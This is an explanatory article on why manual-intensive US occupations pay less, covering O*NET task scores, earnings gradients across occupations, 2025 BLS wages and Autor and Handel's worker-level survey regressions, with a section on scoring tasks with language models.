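# Why manual-intensive occupations pay less: task intensity and earnings across occupations

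## What task intensity measures and how it is matched to pay

In the United States, occupations that rely heavily on physical and hand work, relative to analysis and judgement, pay less on average. Boerma, Tsyvinski and Zimin (2022) found in *Bunching and Taxing Multidimensional Skills* that average earnings fall from 62,000 dollars at the 25th percentile of relative manual intensity to 35,000 dollars at the 75th.

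Economists who study this pattern treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A task is an activity done on the job, such as loading a van or checking an invoice, while a skill is something the worker has. A worker's tasks can therefore change even when the skills they have do not. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, gives the example of a skilled production worker who loses a factory job and goes into food service. The worker's tasks change at once, and the worker probably uses a different set of skills to do them.

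Manual task intensity is how much an occupation relies on physical and hand work, and cognitive task intensity is how much it relies on analysis, information and judgement. Researchers score both relative to other occupations, and relative manual intensity is the ratio of the manual score to the cognitive one. The scores come from questionnaires and expert ratings, not from timing people at work.

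### Where the ratings come from

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation requires. It describes 923 occupations in detail, using 41 general work activities that apply to all of them and more than 19,000 descriptions of specific tasks. It replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the department first published in 1939.

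Workers supply most of the ratings. O*NET (2024) told the US budget office that its staff sample businesses from a commercial list of roughly 18 million establishments, then sample employees in the target occupations. Each employee rates the requirements of their own job on one of three questionnaires, which cover work activities, work context (the conditions in which the job takes place) and knowledge. Trained analysts rate abilities and skills because those questions are more abstract. Experienced workers, supervisors and trainers answer as experts for occupations that are tiny, new or hard to reach. Experts have covered about a quarter of occupations so far, and the share could reach 40 percent by February 2027 because fewer employers and employees now respond.

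O*NET's samples are small. It aims for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire per occupation and considers stopping once it can count on 15, so an occupation's rating for repetitive hand movements, for example, may be the average answer of fewer than two dozen people. Updates are also slow. The U.S. Department of Labor collects data for about 200 occupations a year, so a full round takes more than four years.

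Some rating scales are also better than others. Analysts rate abilities using behavioural anchors, which are short examples of what a given point on the scale demands. The National Academies reported that subject-matter experts agreed closely on where to place them. Anchors for skills can be odd. The "systems evaluation" scale puts working out why a client dislikes a product at level 4 and evaluating a computer system's performance at level 6. Autor cites a National Research Council report whose editors found it hard to imagine any measure that would clearly rank one above the other.

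### From ratings to a ratio

In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and David Autor combined a handful of these items into scores for different kinds of task. According to *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019), these scores have become the standard indices, and most other countries have no comparable data of their own.

| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| Analytical | Analysing data or information; thinking creatively; interpreting information for others |
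| Interpersonal | Establishing and maintaining relationships; guiding, directing and motivating subordinates; coaching and developing others |
| Routine cognitive | Importance of repeating the same tasks; importance of being exact or accurate; structured work |
| Routine manual | Pace set by the speed of equipment; controlling machines and processes; time spent making repetitive motions |
| Physical (non-routine manual) | Operating vehicles, mechanised devices or equipment; time spent using the hands to handle, control or feel objects; manual dexterity; spatial orientation |

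Seven items make up the two manual scores. Workers or occupation experts rate five of them, and analysts rate the other two, dexterity and spatial orientation. "Manual" here means working with hands, machines and vehicles. This is narrower than what most people mean by physical labour, because no item concerns strength, lifting, standing, heat or danger.

The items use different scales, so the construction begins by standardising them. An occupation's standardised score, or z-score, on an item is its rating minus the average rating across occupations, divided by the standard deviation. Zero is the average occupation, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Averaging the items gives the scores in the table. Boerma and colleagues then take the mean of the manual scores and the mean of the cognitive scores, and exponentiate each:

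q_s = exp[(z_s1 + z_s2 + … + z_sn) / n]

Here s stands for manual (m) or cognitive (c), and n is the number of scores of that kind. Exponentiating makes every value positive, so that a ratio makes sense. Relative manual intensity is q_m/q_c, and its logarithm is the mean manual z-score minus the mean cognitive z-score.

In an invented example, kite repairers rate their time spent using their hands at 4.6 on a five-point scale. The average occupation scores 3.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the z-score is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. If the same calculation for the other items leads to scores of 0.8 for routine manual work and 1.2 for physical work, the manual mean is 1.0. If the cognitive scores are −0.7 for analytical, −0.9 for interpersonal and 0.4 for routine cognitive work, their mean is −0.4. Then q_m is e^1.0, or 2.72, and q_c is e^−0.4, or 0.67. The ratio q_m/q_c is about 4.1, and its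 logarithm is 1.4. Among real occupations, Boerma and colleagues put software developers at −1.5, physicians at −0.2, cashiers at 0.7, truck drivers at 1.6 and gardeners at 1.7. Kite repairers would rank a little below truck drivers.

To match task scores to pay, researchers use a household survey that records each worker's occupation and earnings. They give each worker the score of his or her occupation, then compare average earnings with those scores. They rank occupations from the least to the most manual in relative terms, with a quarter of the ranking below the 25th percentile and three quarters below the 75th. An occupation's percentile depends on whether each occupation counts once or in proportion to its workers. The earnings gradient is the difference in average earnings between two such points. It compares different people in different occupations, and nobody in the data has to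 have moved from one to the other.

Many studies report pay gaps as log differences, because these measure proportional differences. A log difference of 0.10 is close to 10 percent, but the approximation gets worse as the gap grows. At a log difference of 0.50, the higher-paid group earns 65 percent more than the lower-paid group, which means the lower-paid group earns 39 percent less than the higher-paid group.

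### What the ratio leaves out

The formula treats one standard deviation on a questionnaire scale as one unit of log task output. Nothing in the questionnaires supports that conversion, so a ratio of 4 does not mean four hours of manual work for each hour of mental work. Boerma and colleagues explicitly make it an identification assumption that the ratio of scores equals the ratio of tasks that workers actually supply. A gradient between percentiles depends much less on this assumption, because exponentiating does not change how occupations rank.

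A more serious difficulty is that an occupation can have a high ratio either because its manual score is high or because its cognitive score is low. A cloakroom attendant with a manual mean of 0.2, barely above average, and a cognitive mean of −1.2 would have a log ratio of 1.4, the same as the kite repairer's. If employers paid for cognitive content alone, both jobs would still pay badly, and the graph would still show earnings falling as relative manual intensity rises. To find out whether manual work itself lowers pay or low cognitive content does, a study has to enter the two scores separately.

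Every worker in an occupation also gets the same score. Occupation-level scores therefore miss differences among workers within an occupation, which Autor considers a likely part of how skills and tasks go together. Autor and Handel, in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, found substantial variation within occupations when they asked individual workers what they did. Fixed scores also miss change over time. According to the survey research that Autor reviews, most of the change in tasks in Germany between 1979 and 1999 happened within detailed occupations, and less came from workers moving between occupations. If a study uses one set of scores for twenty years of earnings, a cashier in 2019 gets the same score as a cashier in 2000, even if the job has changed.

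### Scoring tasks with language models

Choosing a few items from such a large database depends heavily on the researcher's judgment. Autor counted 400 separate rating scales in the 2009 release and described himself as "at best only moderately comfortable" with task measures built from them. In *Measuring Routine and Cognitive Task Indices Using Large Language Models*, Jeong and Lee (2024) tried to avoid this problem by having two language models, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, score 23,825 task descriptions. The models scored each task from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully cognitive) and gave a second score for how routine it was. Jeong and Lee instructed them to stay near 0.5 when in doubt. They then averaged the two models' scores for each task, and averaged those results across the tasks in each occupation.

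GPT-4 and Claude both scored resolving customer complaints at 0.8 on the cognitive scale. Their scores differed for a printing task, marking up layouts and writing typography instructions, which GPT-4 rated 0.7 for routineness and Claude rated 0.4. Across occupations, the cognitive scores have two peaks, a larger one between 0.6 and 0.9 and a smaller one between 0.2 and 0.3.

The method uses every task description, whereas the older one uses a few general items. But it puts manual and cognitive at opposite ends of a single scale, so a surgeon's incision, which demands a great deal of both, should score in the middle, as would tasks the model could not clearly classify. Jeong and Lee add that a second run gives slightly different numbers, and that the models' routineness ratings reflect current technology, which makes the scores a poor guide to work before 2000.

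The official data now also rely partly on language models. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) lists December 2025 work-style ratings for 891 occupations, which combine AI and expert judgement. In the August 2026 release, the ratings for work activities and work context, which supply five of the seven manual items, still drew on workers and occupation experts. A planned revision will expand the work-context elements from 57 to 81 and prepare for AI-assisted data collection. Scores from before and after that revision may not be comparable.

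### Manual is not the same as routine

A routine task follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down for a machine. It may be manual or cognitive. Autor points out that office clerks and assembly-line machine operators have much in common on this measure, although clerks work at desks and operators work on a factory floor. Truck drivers and food-service workers do largely non-routine manual work because they must recognise what is in front of them and adapt to it.

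"Routine" here describes how easily a machine could do a task, not how repetitive the task is for a worker. Mopping a floor is repetitive for a janitor, but a machine that does it has to detect obstacles and adjust to a room that keeps changing. Relative manual intensity averages routine manual and physical work together, so two occupations with the same ratio can differ a good deal in how easily machines could take over their tasks.

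### Four explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that people in cognitive occupations have more schooling and higher ability, and would perhaps earn more in any job. A researcher can check this by comparing workers with the same education and test scores across occupations to see how much of the earnings gradient remains. Tests capture only some of the skills employers pay for, so the remaining gradient is an upper limit on what tasks could explain, but only if workers in cognitive occupations also have more of the skills that tests miss.

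Sorting is the process by which workers with different skills end up in different occupations. It works through comparative advantage, which means being relatively better at one kind of task than at another, compared with other workers. Suppose Ana could earn 30 dollars an hour in analytical work and 20 in manual work, while Ben could earn 15 and 16. Ana is better at both, but Ben has a comparative advantage in manual work, and each takes the job that pays them more. A survey would then show a 14-dollar pay gap between the two occupations. Yet Ana would lose 10 dollars by switching to manual work, and Ben would lose 1 dollar by switching to analytical work, even though it is the better-paid occupation. The gap is therefore not either worker's return to a task, which is the change in a worker's wage from doing more of that task with other things equal.

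Autor regards this as a central problem for the whole approach, because the data don't include what each person would have earned in other occupations. Following the same people as they change jobs helps. Scotese does this for one American cohort, using worker fixed effects, which remove lasting personal differences by comparing each worker only with their own record at other times. But people choose when to switch jobs, and those who switch may differ from those who stay.

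Employers partly determine who holds cognitive jobs by choosing whom to interview. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements, with names and qualifications assigned at random. In management occupations, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men received 18 to 28 percent fewer callbacks than otherwise identical White men. The gaps were largest in jobs heavy in analytical and interpersonal tasks and light in routine ones. Braun and colleagues call their comparison between kinds of job descriptive because tasks were not randomly assigned to vacancies. The same caution applies to the earnings gradient.

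Employers may have to offer extra pay, called a compensating differential, for dangerous or unpleasant jobs. To the extent that manual jobs are harsher, they should then pay more than other jobs open to the same workers, and the raw gradient would understate how much skill and sorting lower pay in manual jobs. Testing this requires separate measures of danger, strain and handwork among workers of similar skill, because the standard manual score measures only handwork.

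Technology is the explanation most often in the news. Task displacement occurs when machines take over tasks that a group of workers used to do. In the model that Autor sets out, displaced workers crowd into tasks at which they have less comparative advantage, which pushes their wages down. Cheaper automated tasks also raise the value of the work that people still do, so their pay may rise or fall overall. Whether firms automate depends on cost as much as feasibility. Nissan used robots heavily to build cars in Japan but far more sparingly in India, where labour was cheaper. A pay gradient measured at one point in time cannot show how much of the gap technology caused, since manual occupations may have paid less long before the machines arrived. Testing the role of technology requires comparing changes in pay over decades between groups that lost many tasks to machines and groups that lost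 few.

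## American workers from 2000 to 2019: earnings by manual intensity

The drop from $62,000 to $35,000 comes from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly household survey. Boerma and colleagues pooled responses from almost 16 million people aged 25 to 60 between 2000 and 2019 and matched them to the occupation scores. They did not adjust average earnings for schooling, age, sex or region, so the gap reflects differences between the people as well as between the jobs.

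Earnings here are pre-tax wage and salary income over the past 12 months. They include commissions, cash bonuses and tips, but only from an employer, so a self-employed gardener with no employer drops out of the sample. Boerma and colleagues also dropped anyone who earned less than 13 weeks' pay at 40 hours a week and half the federal minimum wage. At 7.25 dollars an hour, the federal minimum since 2009, that cutoff is 1,885 dollars a year, which someone on the minimum wage could earn by working five hours a week. The sample therefore keeps many people who work part-time or for only part of the year.

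The fall of 27,000 dollars is about 44 percent of 62,000, or 0.57 as a log difference. Both averages are rounded to the nearest thousand, so the true fall could be from 42 to 45 percent.

With 16 million people, chance has almost no effect on these averages. But everyone in an occupation has the same manual-intensity score, so the comparison uses only several hundred separate measurements of manual work, one for each occupation.

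### Nine occupations

Boerma and colleagues list nine occupations to illustrate the pattern. The last column of the table below shows what workers in each occupation would earn if the occupation fell exactly on a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the nine averages.

| Occupation | Log of relative manual intensity | Average earnings (dollars) | Earnings on the fitted line (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
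| Gardeners | 1.7 | 25,000 | 31,000 |
| Truck drivers | 1.6 | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| Cashiers | 0.7 | 20,000 | 46,000 |
| Police officers | −0.1 | 69,000 | 62,000 |
| Physicians | −0.2 | 198,000 | 65,000 |
| Software developers | −1.5 | 93,000 | 108,000 |
| Financial managers | −1.8 | 98,000 | 121,000 |
| Chief executives | −2.1 | 158,000 | 137,000 |
| Actuaries | −2.7 | 143,000 | 173,000 |

Gardeners earn 83 percent less than actuaries, while the gap between the two percentiles is 44 percent. The first gap is much larger because the nine occupations include some extreme cases, whereas the percentiles compare moderately manual work with moderately cognitive work. The logarithm of the ratio has a roughly bell-shaped distribution across occupations, so most occupations are closer to the middle than gardeners or actuaries are.

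The nine occupations form 36 pairs, and in 29 of them the more manual occupation earns less. The slope of the fitted line is −0.39, so earnings are about 32 percent lower for each extra unit of the log ratio. The line accounts for 60 percent of the variation in log earnings among the nine. Boerma and colleagues chose these occupations as illustrations, so the slope summarises the table and is not an estimate for the whole labour market.

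Cashiers and physicians are the furthest from the line. Cashiers earn half as much as truck drivers, and less than gardeners, even though their manual intensity is only about twice their cognitive intensity, compared with about five times for truck drivers. An unusually high ratio of manual to cognitive intensity therefore doesn't explain cashiers' low pay.

Physicians and police officers have nearly the same ratio, but physicians earn almost three times as much. They also earn more than all four of the less manual occupations in the table. Medical training and licensing are obvious possible explanations, but the ratio measures neither. In the model that Boerma and colleagues build on these data, physicians have more manual and more cognitive skill than police officers. But the researchers infer this from physicians' higher earnings, so it can't also be evidence of why physicians earn more.

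Among the least manual occupations, too, earnings only loosely follow manual intensity. Actuaries have the lowest ratio of the nine but earn less than chief executives. Software developers and financial managers have far lower ratios than physicians but earn about half as much.

A newer paper uses the same survey, years and task scores. Boerma, Ottolini and Tsyvinski (2026), in *Multidimensional Sorting*, list six of the nine occupations, with identical ratios but somewhat lower earnings:

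- Gardeners: 23,000 dollars
- Cashiers: 19,000 dollars
- Police officers: 64,000 dollars
- Physicians: 184,000 dollars
- Financial managers: 92,000 dollars
- Chief executives: 149,000 dollars

*Multidimensional Sorting* doesn't mention a minimum-earnings cutoff in its description of the sample. Including people with very low earnings would lower the averages, but it should do so mainly in occupations with many part-time workers. All six averages are 5 to 8 percent lower, even the one for physicians, very few of whom earn under 2,000 dollars a year. That looks more like a different inflation adjustment than a different group of people. Either way, the ratios between occupations hardly change. Physicians earn 7.9 times as much as gardeners on the older figures and 8.0 times on the newer ones.

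### Official wages in 2025

The survey data stop in 2019. For current pay, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) has averages for May 2025, which come from a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces. These are the figures for the bureau's closest equivalents to the nine occupations:

| Occupation | Mean annual wage (dollars) | Mean hourly wage (dollars) | Median hourly wage (dollars) |
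|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds maintenance workers | 43,220 | 20.78 | 19.27 |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 54,350 | 26.13 | 24.23 |
| Cashiers | 33,220 | 15.97 | 15.83 |
| Police officers | 79,280 | 38.12 | 36.66 |
| Physicians | 277,260 | 133.30 | 130.33 |
| Software developers | 148,100 | 71.20 | 65.38 |
| Financial managers | 186,910 | 89.86 | 80.08 |
| Chief executives | 269,630 | 129.63 | 102.88 |
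| Actuaries | 141,480 | 68.02 | 62.50 |

Some of these groups are broader or narrower than their names suggest. The truck driver group includes people who drive light delivery vehicles or sell goods along a route. Drivers of heavy trucks alone average $59,710. The physician group excludes surgeons, whom the bureau now lists separately at an average of $364,360. Including them would raise the physicians' average to about $283,000.

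This table and the earlier one define pay differently, so the difference between them doesn't measure wage growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers about rates of pay and leaves out overtime and any bonuses not tied to production. The household survey asks people what they received over a year. The employer survey also covers workers of all ages, including teenage cashiers, while Boerma and colleagues exclude workers under 25.

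The pattern is still clear in the mean wages for 2025. A line fitted to them, using the same task ratios, has a slope of −0.37, compared with −0.39 in the older data. Cashiers are still well below the line and physicians far above it.

The official figures also show that some large groups of physical workers earn more than desk workers. The 17.8 million people in office and administrative support average 51,560 dollars, while the 6.4 million in construction and extraction average 65,360. Elevator installers and repairers average 109,820 dollars, and airline pilots average 288,650. Pilots operate vehicles, control machines and judge position in space, all of which count towards the standard manual scores. Their work also takes a good deal of analysis and judgement, so their ratio may be moderate even if their manual score is high.

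A few high earners pull up the mean wage in some of the least manual occupations, which makes the gradient steeper. The mean hourly wage is 26 percent above the median for chief executives and 12 percent above it for financial managers, compared with 8 percent for grounds maintenance workers and 1 percent for cashiers. The effect on the gradient is small among these nine occupations, where the slope is −0.37 with means and −0.35 with medians. Physicians' median wage is almost as high as their mean, so a few very high earners do not explain their distance from the line.

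### Hours and weeks worked

Annual earnings combine how much a job pays with how much of it people do:

annual earnings = hourly pay × hours per week × weeks per year

In logarithms the three parts add up, so the log gap in annual earnings is roughly the log gap in hourly pay plus the log gap in total hours. If workers at the 75th percentile of relative manual intensity worked 10 percent fewer hours a year than workers at the 25th, an invented figure, hours would account for 0.11 of the 0.57 log gap in earnings. The gap in hourly pay would then be 0.47 in logs, or 37 percent instead of 44. If they worked more hours, the gap in hourly pay would be larger than the gap in earnings. The gradient needs an adjustment of this kind before it can be read as a difference in rates of pay.

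Landscaping shows how much hours can affect annual pay. Work is seasonal in much of the country, and a landscaper who has no work from December through March loses a third of the year's pay, even if the hourly rate is decent. Data USA's *Landscaping and groundskeeping workers* puts their average pay in 2024 at 32,498 dollars, 47 percent of the 69,878 average for all occupations. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2025, they averaged 42,290 dollars, 61 percent of the overall average of 69,770. The bureau calculates the annual wage for most occupations by multiplying the mean hourly wage by 2,080, the hours in a full-time year, so its figure is what landscapers would average if they all worked 40 hours a week for 52 weeks.

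In logs, the landscapers' shortfall is about a third smaller on a full-time basis. A year's wage growth can't explain this, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics average for all occupations was 67,920 dollars in May 2024 and rose less than 3 percent over the following year. Differences in coverage may explain some of the change, since the bureau excludes the self-employed, but short hours and missing weeks probably explain most of it.

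The slope across the nine occupations is almost the same on annual earnings as on full-time wages, which is a little surprising given the effect of hours. One reason may be that other changes offset this effect. The financial managers' figure is 91 percent higher in the 2025 table than in the older one, but the police officers' figure is only 15 percent higher. Faster growth in managers' pay would steepen the slope while the full-time basis flattens it. Overtime also matters, because the household survey counts it and the bureau doesn't, which lowers police officers' official wages relative to other workers'.

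The full-time basis also corrects for short hours better than for long ones. If a financial manager works 2,600 hours a year for a salary of $187,000, dividing by 2,080 hours gives $90 an hour, but the manager actually earns $72. To the extent that people in cognitive jobs work long hours on salary, official hourly wages still overstate how much more they earn per hour than people in manual jobs.

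Truck drivers' annual earnings in the household survey are twice those of cashiers, even though driving is more manual. Differences in hours worked could explain part of this gap, but most of it remains in the hourly figures for 2025, in which truck drivers earn 64 percent more.

### Counting occupations or counting workers

The gradient also depends on whether the 25th and 75th percentiles are calculated across occupations or across workers. Counting each occupation once gives the country's 27,000 actuaries the same weight as its 3.1 million cashiers, who would have more than a hundred times as much weight if each worker counted once.

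Treating the nine occupations as the whole economy illustrates the effect of weighting by employment. When they are ranked from least to most manual and each counts once, the 25th percentile falls among financial managers, who earn $98,000, and the 75th among cashiers, who earn $20,000. When they are weighted by employment in May 2025, the 25th percentile falls among physicians, who earn $198,000, and the 75th among truck drivers, who earn $40,000. The drop in earnings between the two percentiles rises from $78,000 to $158,000, although the percentage drop happens to stay at about 80 percent. The percentiles would shift less with several hundred occupations, but there is no reason to expect the two methods to agree exactly.

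It is unclear whether the percentiles of relative task intensity rank workers or occupations. Boerma and colleagues use the survey's sample weights for all their results and size each occupation's circle on their graph by its share of employment, which suggests percentiles of workers. But they describe the gradient as a move between percentiles "across occupations", which would also fit a ranking that counts each occupation once. The safest reading is that typical earnings in a fairly manual occupation are a little over half those in a fairly cognitive one. The gradient doesn't establish that a quarter of American workers are in occupations that average more than 62,000 dollars.

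The choice matters because employment is concentrated in low-paid work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, eight of the ten largest occupations pay less than the national average, ranging from fast food and counter workers at $32,150 to customer service representatives at $46,590. Some of these occupations, such as customer service, involve little physical work.

### The ratio and its two parts

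Using a single ratio puts a restriction on the comparison. Write m for an occupation's manual score, c for its cognitive score and E for its earnings. A study that uses both scores could fit

ln E = a + b_m·m + b_c·c

where b_m is the change in log earnings that goes with one more unit of the manual score at a given cognitive score, and b_c is the same for the cognitive score. A study that uses only the log ratio, m − c, fits

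ln E = a + b·(m − c)

This forces the two effects to be equal and opposite. If a higher cognitive score goes with higher earnings, a higher manual score must go with lower earnings by the same amount, whatever the data would show without this constraint.

The restriction can hide a positive effect of manual work. If b_m is 0.1 and b_c is 0.5, both kinds of task raise pay, but cognitive tasks raise it more. An occupation with half a unit more of m and half a unit less of c than another has the same total, m + c, but a log ratio one unit higher. Its log earnings differ by 0.05 − 0.25, or −0.20. Earnings therefore fall as relative manual intensity rises, even though more manual work would raise pay in either occupation if nothing else changed.

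The ratio also discards the total, which is why the kite repairer and the cloakroom attendant got the same value. This may partly explain why physicians and police officers have similar relative intensity despite very different pay, since surgery and examination require dexterity as well as long study. Unlike the ratio, two separate scores could show whether physicians are higher on both.

*occ2vec* (Mühlbach, 2022) provides a check on the overall pattern because it scores the two kinds of task separately and doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of a few questionnaire items. It uses a language model to turn the O*NET text for each of 873 occupations, including 16,804 task descriptions in total, into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the occupation's meaning. It does the same with a written definition of each kind of task. An occupation's score is the similarity between its numbers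 and those of the definition, so an occupation scores high on manual tasks if its text resembles the definition of manual work.

Average wages were lower in occupations that score high on manual tasks and higher in occupations that score high on abstract tasks, which are close to what other studies call cognitive tasks. Mühlbach also found that these scores agree well with the older measures. So the negative relation between manual tasks and wages doesn't result from dividing one score by the other, or from the few items used in the standard indices.

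But these comparisons use only one score at a time, so low wages in manual occupations could still be due entirely to a lack of abstract work. Ruling that out requires an estimate of b_m, preferably from scores that differ between people with the same job title.

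## The Princeton survey: tasks and wages of individual workers

In the summer of 2008, interviewers telephoned 2,513 Americans in the labour force and asked them, among other things, how much of the working day they spent on physical tasks. The calls were part of the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, a project to develop better survey measures of work and pay. Autor and Handel used the answers to score each worker individually, so two people in the same occupation could have different manual scores. O*NET gives only one score for each occupation.

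### The survey and its scales

*Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (Blinder and Krueger, 2009) reports that the survey firm Westat dialled random numbers and called some households as many as 15 times. Only 17.9 percent responded, which is common for surveys of this type. Westat then weighted the answers to match the population in age, sex, race, education, region and employment. Weighting can't correct for other factors that make people more willing to respond.

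Autor and Handel kept 1,333 of the 2,513 respondents. They dropped people who weren't working, people outside the ages of 18 to 64, 486 people with no usable wage, and 168 who were the only respondent in their occupation, along with some smaller groups. The rest came from 241 detailed occupations, so there were between five and six people per occupation on average. The published study has three scales:

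- **Abstract (cognitive) tasks.** This scale combines the length of the longest document the worker usually reads, how often the worker uses high-school mathematics or above, how often they solve problems that take at least half an hour, and how much of the day they spend managing others.
- **Routine tasks.** This scale combines the share of the day spent on short, repetitive tasks with a complete lack of face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or students.
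- **Manual tasks.** This scale is a single question about the share of the day spent on physical tasks, such as standing, running machines or vehicles, and making or fixing things by hand.

The abstract and routine scales are each the first principal component of their survey items, which is the weighted average that captures as much of the items' joint variation as one number can. That share is 41 percent for the abstract items and 56 percent for the routine ones. All three scales are standardised, so one unit is one standard deviation among workers.

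The Princeton survey's measure of manual work is broader than the O*NET scores because it includes standing. A shop assistant who stands all day but rarely uses a tool could score as high as a bricklayer.

The 2009 working paper has different scales and a smaller sample of 928 people in 91 occupations. Autor and Handel called its scales Data, People and Things, and built the Things scale by combining the physical question with the repetitive-tasks question. A clerk who types the same form all day and does no physical work would get a Things score close to the average, far above that of someone whose work is neither physical nor repetitive. The 2009 coefficients on Things therefore don't separate physical work from repetitive work. The wage results below come from the published version unless otherwise noted.

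### Who does physical work

About 60 percent of workers spent at least half the day on physical tasks, and 47 percent spent almost all of it that way. Among people who hadn't finished high school, 76 percent did physical tasks almost all day, compared with 22 percent of college graduates. Education has a correlation of −0.41 with the manual scale and 0.38 with the abstract scale.

The correlation between manual and abstract tasks is −0.31, so many jobs can involve a lot of both, which a single scale from manual to cognitive would miss. In construction and repair, 74 percent of workers did physical tasks almost all day, but 52 percent also solved a long problem every day, and they used high-school mathematics at least as often as managers did. Their average abstract score was well above that of clerical workers, who mostly sit at desks.

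Autor and Handel measured how much tasks vary within occupations by checking how well a worker's detailed occupation predicted each score. Occupation accounts for about 62 percent of the variation in manual scores, 53 percent in abstract scores and 48 percent in routine scores. The rest is variation among people with the same occupation code.

These shares need adjusting in both directions. With so few people per occupation, 241 occupations would account for about 18 percent of the variation even if tasks had nothing to do with occupation. Allowing for this lowers the share for manual tasks from 62 to about 54 percent. But some of the variation within occupations is noise, which lowers the shares. Two people who do identical work may describe it differently on the phone, and coders can put people in the wrong occupation. Blinder and Krueger explain that trained coders assigned occupations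 from respondents' own words. One person gave "work in the lobby" as an occupation and listed cleaning tables and mopping bathroom floors as the duties.

But noise alone wouldn't produce the patterns Autor and Handel found within occupations. College graduates scored 0.87 standard deviations lower on manual tasks than high-school graduates with similar experience and background. Among people in the same occupation, the gap was still 0.29. Workers interviewed in Spanish did more physical and repetitive work, and far less abstract work, than others in their occupation with the same education. So education partly determines both which occupation people enter and what they do in it.

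### Tasks and hourly wages

The wage regressions use the logarithm of hourly pay, so differences in hours worked don't distort the results as they do with annual earnings. Each row of the table below controls for different variables. When occupation is one of them, the regression allows each occupation its own average wage, so it compares workers only with others in the same occupation.

| Held constant | Abstract | Routine | Manual | Share of wage variation accounted for |
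|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.19 | 30% |
| Education, experience, language, sex and race | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.11 | 45% |
| Occupation | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.15 | 64% |
| All of these | 0.07 | −0.01 | −0.11 | 67% |

When the regression includes only the three task scales, a worker one standard deviation higher on manual tasks earns about 17 percent less. Education and personal background account for roughly two fifths of this gap, measured in logs. With all the controls included, the gap is still about 10 percent, and with a standard error of 0.02 it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

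In the 2009 sample, the lowest and highest possible answers about time spent on physical tasks were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. On that basis, someone who does physical work almost all day earns about 37 percent less than someone who does almost none, or about 23 percent less with all the controls.

Holding tasks constant also shrinks the pay gap between people with different amounts of education. College graduates earned about 70 percent more than high-school graduates with the same experience, language, sex and race. The gap was about 40 percent among those who also reported similar tasks. Some of graduates' higher pay therefore seems to be associated with the work they do, although these regressions can't cleanly separate education from tasks.

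The coefficients in the working paper are similar. Autor and Handel found −0.24 for Things with no controls and −0.10 with all controls. Because the results barely changed when they separated physical from repetitive work, combining the two in 2009 probably didn't make the coefficient negative.

The routine coefficient is less reliable. Autor later called the question about repetitive tasks naive. He and Handel had joined the project shortly before the interviews began and had no time to pilot their questions. They wanted to measure work that could be programmed, but many respondents reported work that felt monotonous. In the published figures, 65 percent of transport workers said they did short, repetitive tasks almost all the time, compared with 43 percent of clerical workers. Driving was much harder to automate than filing, so the answers nearly reverse the order the question was meant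 to capture.

### When occupation scores replace workers' own answers

Autor and Handel also assigned each respondent the O*NET scores of his or her occupation. This provides an estimate of b_m, the change in log pay that goes with a higher manual score at a given cognitive score. Using only the O*NET scores, they found a coefficient of 0.36 for abstract tasks and 0.06 for manual tasks. The manual coefficient has a standard error of 0.03, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

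This is fairly strong evidence that, nationally, occupations with high relative manual intensity seem to pay less mainly because they involve little cognitive work, as in the cloakroom attendant's case. Among occupations with the same cognitive content, those with more handwork don't appear to pay less. However, the sample is small, and the manual score covers only non-routine physical items. Machine-paced and repetitive handwork is part of a separate routine score, which had a coefficient of 0.01.

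Adding workers' own answers to the same regression raised the O*NET manual coefficient to 0.11, while the coefficient on a worker's own physical time was −0.18. The signs are opposite even though the two measures of manual work are largely consistent across occupations, with a correlation of 0.63 between O*NET's score and the survey's occupation averages.

The difference may come from the items in each measure. O*NET's score covers dexterity, spatial orientation and operating vehicles, all of which take some skill. The survey question measures time, so an hour standing at a counter counts as much as an hour wiring a house. Electricians would score high on both measures, and shop assistants mainly on the survey's. When both are in the regression, the O*NET score may partly reflect skilled handwork, and the survey answer may then reflect time on one's feet. Autor and Handel conclude more generally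 that it is difficult to get comparable task measures from different questionnaires.

They also compared how well each worker's own answer and the average answer of the other respondents in the same occupation predicted wages. For abstract tasks, the coefficients were similar, at 0.13 for the worker's own answer and 0.12 for the occupation's average. For manual tasks, they were −0.15 and −0.01. Noise probably doesn't fully explain why the manual average's coefficient is so close to zero. Averaging only four or five respondents' answers does introduce noise that pushes the coefficient towards zero, but the abstract averages used equally few respondents and still predicted wages.

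### A model of who does what

Autor and Handel argue that it is a mistake to read the coefficient of −0.11 as the price of physical work, the way economists read the coefficient on schooling as the return to a year of education. People finish most of their schooling before they start work and take it with them to any job, but their tasks depend on the job, which they choose partly for its pay.

Tasks also come in bundles. A flight attendant has to deal with passengers and do physical work, and can't do the first for one airline and the second for another. An hour of physical work can therefore be worth more in one occupation than in another, and the difference can persist even though workers can change occupations.

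To describe this, they use a model that goes back to the economist A. D. Roy, who wrote in 1951 about how people choose between occupations. With two kinds of task, the log wage w of worker i in occupation j is

w_ij = a_j + λ_jA·A_i + λ_jM·M_i + μ_i

A_i and M_i are how much analytical and physical work worker i can do in a given time. λ_jA and λ_jM are occupation j's returns to each, and neither is negative. The intercept a_j is the part of the log wage that doesn't depend on these skills. It can be very low in an occupation such as flying, where an untrained person would do more harm than good. The term μ_i is anything else about the worker that affects pay. Each worker knows what every occupation would pay and takes the best offer.

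In the model, therefore, no occupation can have both a higher intercept and a higher return to every task than another occupation. If roofing had both advantages over plastering, every plasterer would become a roofer.

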